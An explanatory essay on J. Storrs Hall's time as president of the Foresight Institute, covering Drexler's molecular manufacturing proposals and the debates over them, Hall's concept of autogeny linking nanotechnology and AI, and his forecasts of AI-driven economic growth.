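# J. Storrs Hall at the Foresight Institute: molecular nanotechnology and the future of AI

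## The Foresight Institute and how Hall came to lead it

J. Storrs Hall is a computer scientist who writes about nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and the ethics of machines. In 2009 and 2010 he was president of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to educate the public about nanotechnology. At the institute and on its blog, Nanodot, Hall argued that advanced nanotechnology and human-level AI are the same kind of technology, because each can produce more of itself. He expected the two to speed up the world economy enormously, though over years and decades rather than overnight. People at Foresight used the word "nanotechnology" in a much narrower sense than is usual now.

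### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler wanted a way to make things of any size with every atom in a chosen place, which is called molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. Most of what is sold as nanotechnology consists of small things, such as fine particles, thin coatings and tiny transistors. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested Drexler's more ambitious idea in 1959, and in 1981 Drexler published a technical paper proposing a route to it. Engineers would redesign proteins, the molecular machinery of living cells, to hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. They would use those machines to build better ones, and after several such generations they would have machines that could build almost any structure they specified.

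Drexler presented the proposal to a general audience in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, the book starts from the idea that much of what we care about depends on how atoms are arranged, which is what distinguishes computer chips from sand and healthy tissue from diseased tissue. Human tools have always handled atoms in bulk. Drexler argued that a technology that placed them individually could repair cells from the inside, make space travel cheap and produce most goods for little more than the cost of the raw materials.

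Drexler gave two arguments for his claims about machines that nobody had yet built. The first came from biology. Cells already run on molecular machines that build very complicated things, so such machines are possible. The second took him six more years and a doctoral thesis at MIT, published in 1992 as *Nanosystems*, in which he calculated from known physics and chemistry what systems of molecular machines could do. He called this kind of work exploratory engineering, which means finding out what natural law permits well before anyone has the tools to make it. The method can give some confidence about where a technology will end up, but very little about when, and Foresight acknowledges in its history that nobody can predict "how, when, and at what cost" the technology will arrive.

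The design changed considerably between the two books. In the 1986 version, microscopic machines called *assemblers* did the building, and an assembler that could also build a copy of itself was a *replicator*. Swarms of them would make large objects. Drexler himself raised the worry that a machine able to copy itself from whatever material was around might not stop. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage in which he imagined artificial "bacteria" that would out-compete the real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem.

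By the time of *Nanosystems*, Drexler had dropped the idea of a swarm of tiny self-replicating machines. In a letter for *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) called such machines "needlessly complex and inefficient". He replaced them with the nanofactory, a box about the size of a microwave oven that turns simple industrial chemicals into finished products. Fixed machines inside it, each far too small to see, bond molecular fragments onto a workpiece at set positions and angles. Other machines join the resulting blocks into larger and larger ones until the product is complete, a process called convergent assembly that the engineer Ralph Merkle worked out. The machines do not move about or feed themselves. According to the Foresight Institute's press release *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a single machine taken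 out of the factory is as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

Drexler wrote that technical studies indicated a 10-kilogram nanofactory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, and that the main cost would be raw materials, at around a dollar a kilogram. He compared it to the computer, which replaced the typewriter, the calculator and the record player because it can arrange bits in any pattern. A nanofactory would do the same with small pieces of matter.

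The 2004 press release announced "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Manufacturing could still grow exponentially without the swarm, because a nanofactory could make the parts of another nanofactory. Suppose a nanofactory takes five hours to produce its own weight, it and all its copies make only more factories, and assembling the parts takes no extra time. There would be two factories after five hours, four after ten, and about a thousand after fifty. Limits on feedstock, power and space would disrupt this doubling long before the numbers became absurd, but the pattern interested Hall, who later called a system's ability to produce more of itself "autogeny".

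Both assemblers and nanofactories remain proposals, and the scientific establishment of the time was unenthusiastic about both. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003 that assemblers were physically impossible. Drexler says that Smalley refuted only the cartoon version, the swarming "nanobots" of films and video games, and that organisers of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government's multi-billion-dollar research programme, kept molecular manufacturing out of it because gray goo frightened people. This is his side of the dispute, but the money did go largely to materials and small devices. Foresight's historians also blame gray goo, saying that scientists did not want to be blamed for a danger they thought impossible, or be expected to produce medical miracles they could not see how to build. In 2006 a committee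 of the National Research Council reviewed the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Drexler welcomed the report as vindication, which seems generous, since the committee found, in a passage he quotes himself, that the performance of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it asked for experiments.

### Why AI was there from the start

A product with billions of deliberately placed parts needs a design, and Drexler expected machines to do much of the designing. In the chapter on thinking machines in *Engines of Creation*, he described software that would automate engineering and scientific inquiry, and he left open whether it could be conscious. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in the book's foreword that once people could make molecular-scale parts, they might assemble trillions of tiny processors into an intelligent machine.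 So in 1986 each technology was already expected to help bring about the other. Twenty years later, Drexler was disappointed with progress in software and wrote in his anniversary letter that advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas.

Hall constantly used two terms from AI in his writing. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human thinking abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks. Researchers who wanted to build it had their own conference series from 2008, which an announcement in ILLC's *News and Events* described as devoted to general intelligence "at the human level and ultimately beyond". Some of them expected AGI to be followed by the *Singularity*, a period of very rapid change after machines exceed human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularise the idea. People disagree a good deal about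 what would change and how fast, and Hall preferred to measure the change by the growth rate of the world economy.

### What Foresight did

Foresight spent its first years bringing together researchers from unconnected fields. After smaller meetings at MIT in 1987 and in Seattle in early 1989, it held its first full conference in Palo Alto in October 1989, with protein designers, chemists who modelled molecules on computers, and physicists who had learned to image and move single atoms. It held an invitation-only conference in 1991, a conference for investors, students and policymakers in 1992, and then a long series of technical meetings.

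Foresight awarded the first Feynman Prize in 1993 to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at Caltech, for modelling a tool that would pull single hydrogen atoms off a surface. The second, in 1995, went to Nadrian Seeman of New York University, who had built cubes and other solid shapes out of DNA. From 1997 Foresight gave one prize a year for theory and another for experiment. In 1996 it also set up a $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize for the first team to demonstrate both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had claimed it when Foresight wrote its history some twenty years later, which suggests how far the prizewinning science was from the machines in the books. By 2005 Foresight's staff thought that a main reason people did not take advanced nanotechnology seriously was that there was no clear path to it from current laboratory work. They spent two years on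 a technology roadmap with the research organisation Battelle, and it came out in October 2007. Hall was in its working group.

Foresight started Nanodot in May 2000 to report progress on all this. According to the institute's history, the first post was about AI. In it, Foresight Institute (2000) carried a note from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on machine intelligence, announcing "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", a long paper on how to build a general intelligence, in particular a "seed" AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. It is doubtful that this was the first post, because three others, including one about gray goo, appear below it on the archive page, and blogs usually list older posts lower. Yudkowsky (2000) also announced the paper on a mailing list, in *SITE*, and signed as a Senior Associate of Foresight, the institute's title for members who had pledged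 five years of support.

Foresight in turn supported work on AI. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to make such a system safe. Drexler endorsed it as Foresight's chairman, and credited its publisher, the Singularity Institute, with starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. In October 2008 Foresight was a partner in that institute's Singularity Summit in San Jose, and Foresight staff told readers of its blog, Nanodot, that they would recognise many of the speakers. Convergence08, a meeting on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science affect one another, followed a month later in Mountain View. AI was still a side interest for Foresight, which had called itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute since 2005. A Nanodot post on robots from this period opens with what amounts to an apology for straying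 from the blog's subject.

### Hall's appointment and departure

Hall's background was in computing. He took a degree in mathematics at Drew University in 1976 and then spent twenty years at Rutgers, first as a programmer and later as a designer of computer systems. His 1994 doctorate was on associative processing, in which a computer looks up data by its content rather than its address. He also worked on getting computers to design things, and one of his programs could design a microprocessor from a description of the instructions it should execute. This was a small example of the automated engineering that Drexler had been hoping for.

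Hall first pursued nanotechnology alongside his other work. He founded sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group, and moderated it for a decade, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall*. His best-known invention is utility fog, a proposed material made of tiny robots that link together to take whatever form the user wants. In 2004 he co-founded Nanorex, which was writing design software for molecular machines, and he was its chief scientist for about two years, according to The World Transformed's *J. Storrs Hall*. His book *Nanofuture* (2005) explained molecular machines to general readers and won Foresight's communication prize. In *Beyond AI* (2007), Hall treated human-level AI as possibly imminent, only a year after Drexler had described the field as short of ideas, and argued that such machines should have a conscience.

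Hall was one of the few people who had written technical work on both molecular nanotechnology and AI, and his papers show the two interests developing together. In 1999 he published on self-replicating manufacturing systems. By 2006 he was asking in print whether AI was near a takeoff point, the stage at which its progress starts to feed on itself, and in 2007 he published an analysis of self-improving AI.

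Shortly before he took the job, Hall wrote in a year-end message to Foresight's members, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, that nanotechnology and AI would begin to have major effects outside the laboratory within a decade or two. Foresight announced him as president on 11 February 2009, in *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009). An earlier president, Scott Mize, whose 2004 appointment Nanotechnology Now reported, also came from outside the founding pair. Peterson, who stepped down to vice president, said she chose Hall because, with his expertise, Foresight's range could "broaden to include a wider variety of coming technologies". She valued his grasp of how nanotechnology interacts with other advanced fields, and thought it would help Foresight promote the benefits and head off the harms.

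The change shows in how Foresight described itself and in what it did. In 2004 its press releases called it an organisation focused on nanotechnology. The 2009 announcement said it would promote the benefits of nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology and help to avoid their dangers, and later that year the institute dropped "Nanotech" from its name. In January 2010 Foresight held a conference on both molecular manufacturing and AGI. It also sponsored a roadmap for AGI, much as it had for nanotechnology three years before. Hall was one of the AGI roadmap's editors, and in March he went to Lugano to help present a first version at that year's AGI conference.

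He resigned almost as soon as he was back. In a post of two sentences, the Foresight Institute's *Ave atque Vale* ("hail and farewell"), he gave medical reasons and a wish to concentrate on his AI research. The post is undated, but its neighbours on the blog narrow things down. In one Foresight Institute archive it comes just after an item about a webcast "tomorrow March 12". In another, the page headed by the Foresight Institute's *Nominations now open for 2010 Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology*, it comes just before an offer of a free pass to a manufacturing conference on 14 and 15 April. So he left between 11 March and the middle of April 2010, after thirteen or fourteen months. (Hall's own list of talks has him speaking at that same conference in April.)

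Peterson was president again by the end of 2011, though it is unclear exactly when she returned to the post. That December, in the Foresight Institute's *Holiday Greetings from Foresight!*, she introduced her elected successor, Larry Millstein, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in chemistry and molecular biology. Both wrote about what atomically precise technology could do for the world, and neither mentioned AI.

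## Why Hall thought nanotechnology and AI belong together

Hall brought AI into a nanotechnology institute because he traced the promise of both fields to one property, autogeny. In *Autogenous or autopoietic?*, on the Foresight Institute's Nanodot, he defined it as the ability of a system of machines to make more of itself or, more loosely, to make its own parts and fit or replace them as needed. He argued two points that need separate evidence: that a nanofactory and a learning mind both have this property, and that each would help people build the other.

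### The argument from autogeny

A machine shop is an everyday example. Its lathes and milling machines can cut most of the parts for more lathes and milling machines, so one shop can equip another. A nanofactory would do the same with far greater precision and without a machinist. In *Foresight 2010*, the Foresight Institute's announcement of a conference on the subject, Hall added that "a learning mind is clearly autogenous". He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that a mind can use what it learns to learn more, as a child who learns to read can then learn from books.

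Self-replication matters because a system that makes more of itself can keep doubling, as nanofactories would. According to Hall, the nanotechnology of 1989 promised both atomic precision and machines that make more machines, but the world had pursued the precision and neglected the replication. Biologists routinely used enzymes that copy DNA, while chemists and surface physicists had no comparable tools. He thought seemingly dull details would turn out to be crucial, such as "feedstock closure", which is roughly whether a system can make all its parts from the raw materials it gets. These details affect how real a danger gray goo is and how far the technology might displace existing industries.

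In "Foresight, with Peripheral Vision", Hall used a satellite navigator to illustrate the missing property. A car GPS unit of 2008 held the road map of a continent, planned routes about as well as a good human navigator, spoke English and understood some spoken commands. It would have astonished an AI researcher of the 1960s. But owning one does not help anybody build the next AI device, because programmers worked out how to navigate and built the result into the unit, which cannot learn a second skill. A chess program has the same limitation. We call a good human player intelligent because the player learned the game by watching, imitating and practising, and for Hall intelligence was this capacity to build skills. His parallel from nanotechnology was the iPod, which could hold the text of ten tons of books because its circuits approached molecular size, but was no use for making a cell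 repair machine.

The example is slightly oversimplified. Computers have helped people make better computers since the first compiler (a program that turns readable code into machine instructions), and sales of gadgets help pay for the chips that AI researchers use. Hall allowed for some of this later in the same essay, writing that software could support autogeny "at a number of levels short of true AI". His other candidates were desktop fabricators, factories where humanoid robots make humanoid robots, and biotechnology, which starts from organisms that already reproduce. So autogeny comes in degrees, which depend largely on how much of the process still needs people.

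Hall blamed the drift towards gadgets on money. In his account, AI researchers in the 1960s were trying to build a machine that could think and converse, and in the 1970s their budget attracted political attention. People who were not getting the money had it redirected to applications, and the 1980s became the decade of expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have drawn from human specialists. Hall wrote that the "Kefauver Amendment" had made it illegal for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund any basic research. He seems to have meant the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which was less sweeping. It limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose.

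Hall thought nanotechnology went the same way two decades later. In the Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*, he defended the basic science that the US government was funding, but complained that a tenth of one percent of the budget (about a million dollars a year, on his figures) would have paid for a thorough feasibility study of molecular manufacturing. He would have spent the whole billion on a thousand small teams. Following a suggestion of Feynman's, they would use ordinary machine tools to build a working set a quarter of the size, then use that set to build another a quarter of *its* size, and keep going. Five such steps shrink a motor about a thousandfold. A team could claim to have reached a given scale only by demonstrating a complete manufacturing base there, which makes autogeny the measure of progress.

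Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield who writes the blog Soft Machines, disagreed with Hall about funding. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science. Scanning tunnelling microscopy, which can image and move single atoms, had probably received around £1 billion. Funding fell when Don Eigler's work on manipulating atoms did not bring the hoped-for advances. Jones granted that the competitive and specialised culture of American science works against grand visions like Drexler's. Hall could have replied that spreading a billion pounds over unconnected experiments was exactly his complaint. Neither could point to a sustained attempt to develop molecular nanotechnology as a whole, successful or not.

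### How each would speed up the other

Hall's practical reason for treating nanotechnology and AI together was that each supplies what the other lacks. AI would design and control molecular machines, and nanotechnology would provide computers for AI, along with sensors and moving parts for robots.

Hall's argument was more developed on how AI would help design nanotechnology than on how nanotechnology would help AI. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, he recalled the old prediction that automated design would produce systems too complex for human designers. He thought this had come true so completely that nobody noticed any more, since no one could design a modern engineered system with pencil and paper. More capable AI would go further. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* gives the example of Drexler's idea for a space suit made with molecular machinery. Even after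 somebody demonstrated the basic machines in a laboratory, an enormous amount of engineering might remain before the suit worked and was safe to wear. AI engineers, and human engineers using AI, could greatly cut that time. Nanotechnology would help AI by making computers cheaper, which would let many more people experiment with it. Hall expected AI to arrive about a decade before nanotechnology, so in practice most of the help would go from AI to nanotechnology.

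### The 2010 conference and the two roadmaps

Foresight made this the subject of its January 2010 conference, "The Synergy of Molecular Manufacturing and AGI". Computing had been growing about ten times as fast as the fastest economies, and the conference's stated purpose was to examine how manufacturing and intellectual work might come to grow at a similar rate, and what would follow. Foresight later posted seventeen videos. Speakers included people from Cornell, Stanford and the AI company Syntience. The Singularity Institute contributed "Don't Fear the Singularity, but Be Careful: Friendly AI Design", so the programme covered the dangers of AI as well as its speed. The economists Robin Hanson and David Friedman also spoke, but an attendee complained in SKMurphy's *Foresight 2010 Conference Day Two* (2010) that neither seemed to address what molecular manufacturing and AI might yield, which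 was supposed to be the point of the meeting.

Hall's own talk compared the two fields with older technologies. The slides for it, by Hall, in *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI*, divide the history of a technology into five stages:

| Stage | Steam power | Flight | Nanotechnology | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspiration | Horses | Birds | Life | Brains |
| Theory | Discovery of the atmosphere | Aerodynamics of lift | Molecular biology, chemistry, mechanical engineering | Computation, control theory, brain science and psychology |
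| Experiment | Newcomen's engine, mine pumps | Lilienthal's gliders, wind tunnels | Nanodevices, positional chemistry | Computers, software, networks |
| Technical takeoff | Watt, machine tools | Wright brothers | Molecular machine tools | Self-improving software |
| Economic takeoff | Railways, steamships, factories | Airmail, fighters, passenger service | Nanofactories, cheap super-materials | Trainable AI, useful robots, robot cars |

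A technical takeoff proves that the concept works and attracts money. Hall thought the route to it hardly mattered, since people would do everything differently afterwards. He also thought that for many technologies "autogeny is the key", meaning that the technology helps to make more of itself. Flight is an awkward fit, because it became an industry even though the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not help to make aeroplanes. Autogeny therefore cannot explain how every idea becomes an industry. It is supposed to explain a stronger effect, growth that feeds on itself.

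Foresight also helped produce roadmaps for both fields. The 2007 nanosystems roadmap received money from the Waitt Family Foundation and Sun Microsystems, and three US national laboratories hosted its working groups. It starts from DNA and proteins, which assemble themselves. In Foresight's description, engineers would use these molecules to hold other components in place to build a first generation of productive machines. Those machines would make tougher, non-biological ones. After several more stages, mechanical construction would replace self-assembly and the machinery would grow to desktop size.

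The AGI roadmap, which began at a weekend workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, was harder to produce. Hall reported in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* that "we don't really know how intelligence works", or even whether it rests on a few powerful principles or a huge collection of tricks. The group published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), with Hall among its twelve authors. They admitted that they had begun with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target. They used a child's mental development as a scale and placed seven test scenarios along it, but did not map any routes between them. At the workshop, Hall had proposed a test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. The robot may ask questions, but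 nobody may physically help it. He chose coffee because programming the robot for every kitchen would cost more than building a coffee maker into it, so the only economical approach is a robot that learns.

### Could the machines work?

All this assumes that somebody can build a nanofactory, which Richard Smalley denied. Baum (2003) introduced the full exchange between Smalley and Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had argued earlier that a machine placing single atoms would need several tiny fingers to control everything near the reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do, and that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms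 inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without anything holding them.

Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant something that worked like an enzyme on dry surfaces in a vacuum, he wrote, nobody knew of any such chemistry. Drexler replied that a nanofactory contains no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices replace solvents and random motion, and they prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping reactive molecules apart until the right moment. Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He argued that a robot arm that pushes two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He had never seen a convincing argument that the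 list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler cited calculations, but only experiments could settle how long the list was, and in 2003 there were few to cite.

Jones accepted that molecular machines are possible, since cells are full of them, and doubted that they could look like Drexler's. On his blog, in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he set out problems that he thought researchers could start on straight away:

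- Tiny gears have a lot of surface, and surfaces rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters end up with a coat of something like graphite.
- At room temperature every part wobbles, including the mountings. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a positioning arm could hold steady to within an atom's width, but a whole mechanism needs more than that.
- Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Friction makes heat, which makes the surfaces less stable.
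- Drexler's electric motor existed only in outline.
- The machinery needs a near-perfect vacuum, yet it has to take in raw materials and let out products. The pumps in cell membranes are flexible and let some wrong molecules through.
- Nobody had explained how to get from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones.

The challenges reinforce one another, which makes them harder to dismiss than Smalley's objections about fat and sticky fingers. They also weaken the argument from biology. Cells use random motion and self-assembly, so their success is evidence for soft machines that work the same way, but much weaker evidence for rigid diamond ones. Still, Jones joined the working group for the nanosystems roadmap, and said in the comments under his post that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal, he would reject it and award $2 million for preliminary studies. In 2014 he still found the step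 from soft machines to hard ones completely unclear, but said he couldn't rule it out on specific technical grounds.

The Foresight Institute's *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues* responds to his emphasis on machines that *do* things, such as delivering drugs or processing information. It argues that people need better systems for making things before they can build better systems for doing things. This repeats the argument from autogeny, which explains why the goal would be valuable but doesn't show that anyone can reach it.

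### Copying a factory and improving a mind

Even if the machines work, it is doubtful that a nanofactory and a learning mind have the same property in any useful sense. A factory that makes a second factory needs materials, energy and the old design. It needs no new ideas, and the thousandth copy is no harder to make than the first. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, but Hall cared about a mind that becomes more capable, and each improvement may need a discovery that is harder or easier than the last. We can't predict from a factory's doubling rate whether those discoveries will get harder or easier.

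Hall's post on the definition of autogeny contrasts it with autopoiesis, a term from biology for systems that continually rebuild their own parts. He wrote that minds do this as they learn and forget, whereas a simple nanofactory is "merely" autogenous and somebody has to repair it from outside when it breaks. He thought autogeny and autopoiesis could overlap while a manufacturing system was growing, with better machines replacing the crude early ones, but someone would still have to design the better machines. In his essay on when the Singularity might come, he also conceded that the goal of AI was less well understood than that of nanotechnology. Putting nanotechnology and AI in one class is therefore risky, because engineers knew roughly what a self-extending factory would look like, but nobody knew the "key trick", how to get a mind to extend itself.

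The claim that nanotechnology and AI would each help to build the other is therefore better supported than the claim that they are alike. A factory that can copy itself still needs designs, which an AI could produce but could not build without a factory.

### The evidence by late 2026

Experimenters have now done some of what Smalley thought impossible. The work comes from CBN Nano Technologies. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reverses this. The tip ends in a flat patch of silicon, and tall, rigid molecules on the opposite surface serve as tools for building on the patch. The operator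 can bring one tool after another to the same spot. The first result was the removal of hydrogen atoms.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures...*, Kirby (2026) then placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and bonded further pairs to them. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports adding carbon and removing silicon atoms. Future Timeline (2026) explains that the tool carries the two carbon atoms as part of its own structure rather than gripping them. The atoms bond to the silicon, and their link to the tool breaks when it withdraws.

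These experiments use neither water nor enzymes, so Smalley was wrong to think that precise chemistry required them. His short list of reactions has held up better, because so far it contains the removal of a few kinds of atom and the addition of carbon pairs. Jones's worries about cost also look sound. The experiments mostly ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero in an ultra-high vacuum, according to *Teaching Atoms to Bond*, a forum post on the work. In a 2008 argument under the Soft Machines post *Coming soon (or not)*, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov argued that machinery able to mass-produce solar cells and factories would pay for itself even if it needed a high vacuum and liquid helium. Jones replied that industrial processes that need either one are "very, very painful and expensive", and that he could not immediately think of one that needed both. Anissimov's point is fair,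 but it assumes machinery that can copy itself, which nobody has demonstrated.

The company's history partly supports both sides of the old dispute over funding. A small, determined group achieved what large government programmes had not attempted, as Hall would have predicted. But it took the group at least eighteen years, counting from the Nanofactory Corporation, to achieve a few reactions on a cold surface. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, which is sympathetic to the work, notes that the result is not a molecular assembler. A full-sized microscope does all the positioning, and the tools do not make more tools. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the first comprehensive description of a possible route from such experiments to a working nanofactory dates from 2025. The Feynman Grand Prize was still unclaimed in 2026, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page.

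AI has come much closer to closing its loop. It now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, including code for building later models, so it helps make its own successors, which Hall's satellite navigator could not do. Hall said AI systems would have to learn most of their skills instead of having programmers write them in, and they now do so through training. The loop is not fully closed by Hall's test, because people set the goals and the laboratories rely on outside suppliers for chips, buildings and electricity that they cannot make themselves.

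AI is also helping with molecular design, as Hall expected. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that deep learning, the method behind current AI, has opened a path to molecular machinery by producing breakthroughs in protein engineering. The 2007 roadmap recommended this soft route, which also fits Jones's preferences. David Baker, who won a Feynman Prize in 2004, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. AI systems now propose new materials too. However, nobody has assembled designed proteins into a system that makes more of itself.

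Molecular manufacturing has not helped AI. AI runs on chips with nanoscale features, which Hall was willing to call nanotechnology "by some definitions", but conventional factories make them, and those factories cannot copy themselves.

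## How fast and how soon: Hall's forecasts and their rivals

Hall expected nanotechnology and AI to make the world economy double about once a year instead of once every fifteen years. He worked this out in "Singularity", a series of six essays on Nanodot in 2009. He thought the change would take about a decade, probably in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. Robin Hanson, the economist who supplied most of his numbers, expected a much larger jump in growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI might take off too quickly for annual growth figures to mean much.

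### From infinity to a doubling every year

Hall, a mathematician by training, disliked the word "Singularity" because in mathematics it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite time. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he argued that feedback produces exponential growth, which may be very fast but never reaches infinity. He also didn't think greater-than-human intelligence was new, since a person with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard to do unaided. He thought smarter people and machines matter because they get more done, so he measured the Singularity by economic growth.

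Hanson had already looked for earlier jumps in that rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast as farming populations did. Hanson thought the next jump might well be about as large.

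Hall found this "a bit hard to swallow". If every era lasts for about the same number of doublings, and each jump shortens the doubling time by the same large factor, then infinitely many eras fit into a finite time and growth again becomes infinite. So he assumed that the jumps shrink. The factor had fallen roughly fourfold, from 250 to 60. Another fourfold fall would make the next factor 15, cutting a doubling time of 15 years to one year. The next two factors would be about 4 and 1, at which point growth would stop accelerating.

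He had a second reason for choosing a year. Each jump, he thought, followed an advance in handling information, and the pace of that advance foreshadowed the new economy. From the 1700s the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years, as the industrial economy later did. Computers and the internet were doubling in about a year. Hall admitted that this was "a shot in the dark", and his example for agriculture is poor, because writing came thousands of years after farming. (He also counted cave paintings and tally marks.)

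The factor of four is the weak point in Hall's forecast, because he calculated it from only two jumps, with no third to test it on, and it depends heavily on how one reads the data. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the model he preferred, the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, which makes the two jumps about 250-fold and 145-fold. Applied to those figures, Hall's method gives a next jump of about 85-fold and a doubling time of four weeks. Hanson's simpler model has an extra stage between farming and industry, and its candidates for the next doubling time range from about 18 days to four years and include one year. Hall's one-year doubling time is therefore one of several possible readings of economic history. A contributor to the online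 discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the same history, thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal argument.

Hall also argued for the figure from engineering. In the Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about*, he wrote that physical production could grow like computing if a nanofactory could copy itself in a year and a half, and he spoke of "a 70% economic growth mode". Doubling every 18 months gives about 59% growth a year, and 70% would require a copy roughly every 16 months. The error is minor, because 59% annual growth would still multiply an economy a hundredfold in a decade. A bigger difficulty is that nanofactories would copy themselves more slowly if they also made goods for people to use.

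*Nanotechnology* (Hall, 2024), a primer for policymakers, again begins with technological revolutions that arrive faster each time, from agriculture to printing to computers.

### Early retirement

In the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, written after he chaired a workshop on the future of AGI, Hall explained what the growth forecast would mean for wages. Once a human-level AI runs on ordinary computers, the cost of its work falls as fast as the cost of computing. An AI that cost a million dollars in 2020 would cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, "give or take a decade". That means the price would halve about once a year. Nobody could compete with a one-dollar worker, so people would have to live on income from capital. Christine Peterson suggested calling this "early retirement", and Hall preferred her phrase to "Singularity" because it sounded like something people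 could plan for.

He estimated the cost of the hardware in *Early retirement*, a follow-up from the Foresight Institute. The roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina to estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion computer instructions a second. Hall thought a tenth of that might be enough. Graphics chips then cost about $2,500 per trillion operations a second, so the hardware for a mind already cost between $25,000 and $250,000, and by 2020 it would cost a few thousand dollars at most. By this estimate, his million-dollar example was far too pessimistic about hardware, and the obstacle was that nobody knew what software to run.

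### What would slow growth down

Hall thought bottlenecks would do the most to slow progress. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1*, he considered a workshop with computer-controlled lathes. The computer may halve in price every year, but this saves the workshop little if the lathes, floor space and power still cost the same. He compared this to Amdahl's Law in computing, which implies that if half of a program must run one step at a time, the program can never run more than twice as fast, however many processors share the other half.

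Hall took the point from Hanson (1998), who argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that explosive growth needs a technology that raises the return on even the worst investment anyone makes. Such a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital at once. No technology had done that, but Hanson thought the accumulation of all new technologies might do so in about a century and a half.

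Hall also expected diminishing returns to slow the takeoff. In the Foresight Institute's *The heavily-loaded takeoff*, he estimated that his text editor from around 1980 gave him at least a tenth of the value of the one he used when writing the piece, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing. People put the first units of any resource to the best uses, and use later units for things like animated buttons. So he told his readers to relax, because "the really weird stuff" would not arrive until after mid-century. He expected that by 2100 there would be a base on Mars, and more people living on the oceans than lived in the whole world in 2009.

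This is hard to reconcile with his growth forecast. Economic output measures what goods are worth to buyers, not how many operations or machines went into them. In the text editor example, 100,000 times as much computing produced at most ten times the value. If the whole economy behaved that way, doubling its computing every year would raise output by only about 15% a year. Hall said that some uses, such as scientific simulation, keep benefiting from more power, so 15% is too low as a general estimate. But he never explained how value could double every year if most extra capacity goes to less and less valuable uses.

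Many economists now take bottlenecks more seriously than Hall did. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which "weak links" in production hold AI back so much that output is only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones also points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and semiconductors (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Hall would have to reply that none of these inventions could do the work of the people who invented them.

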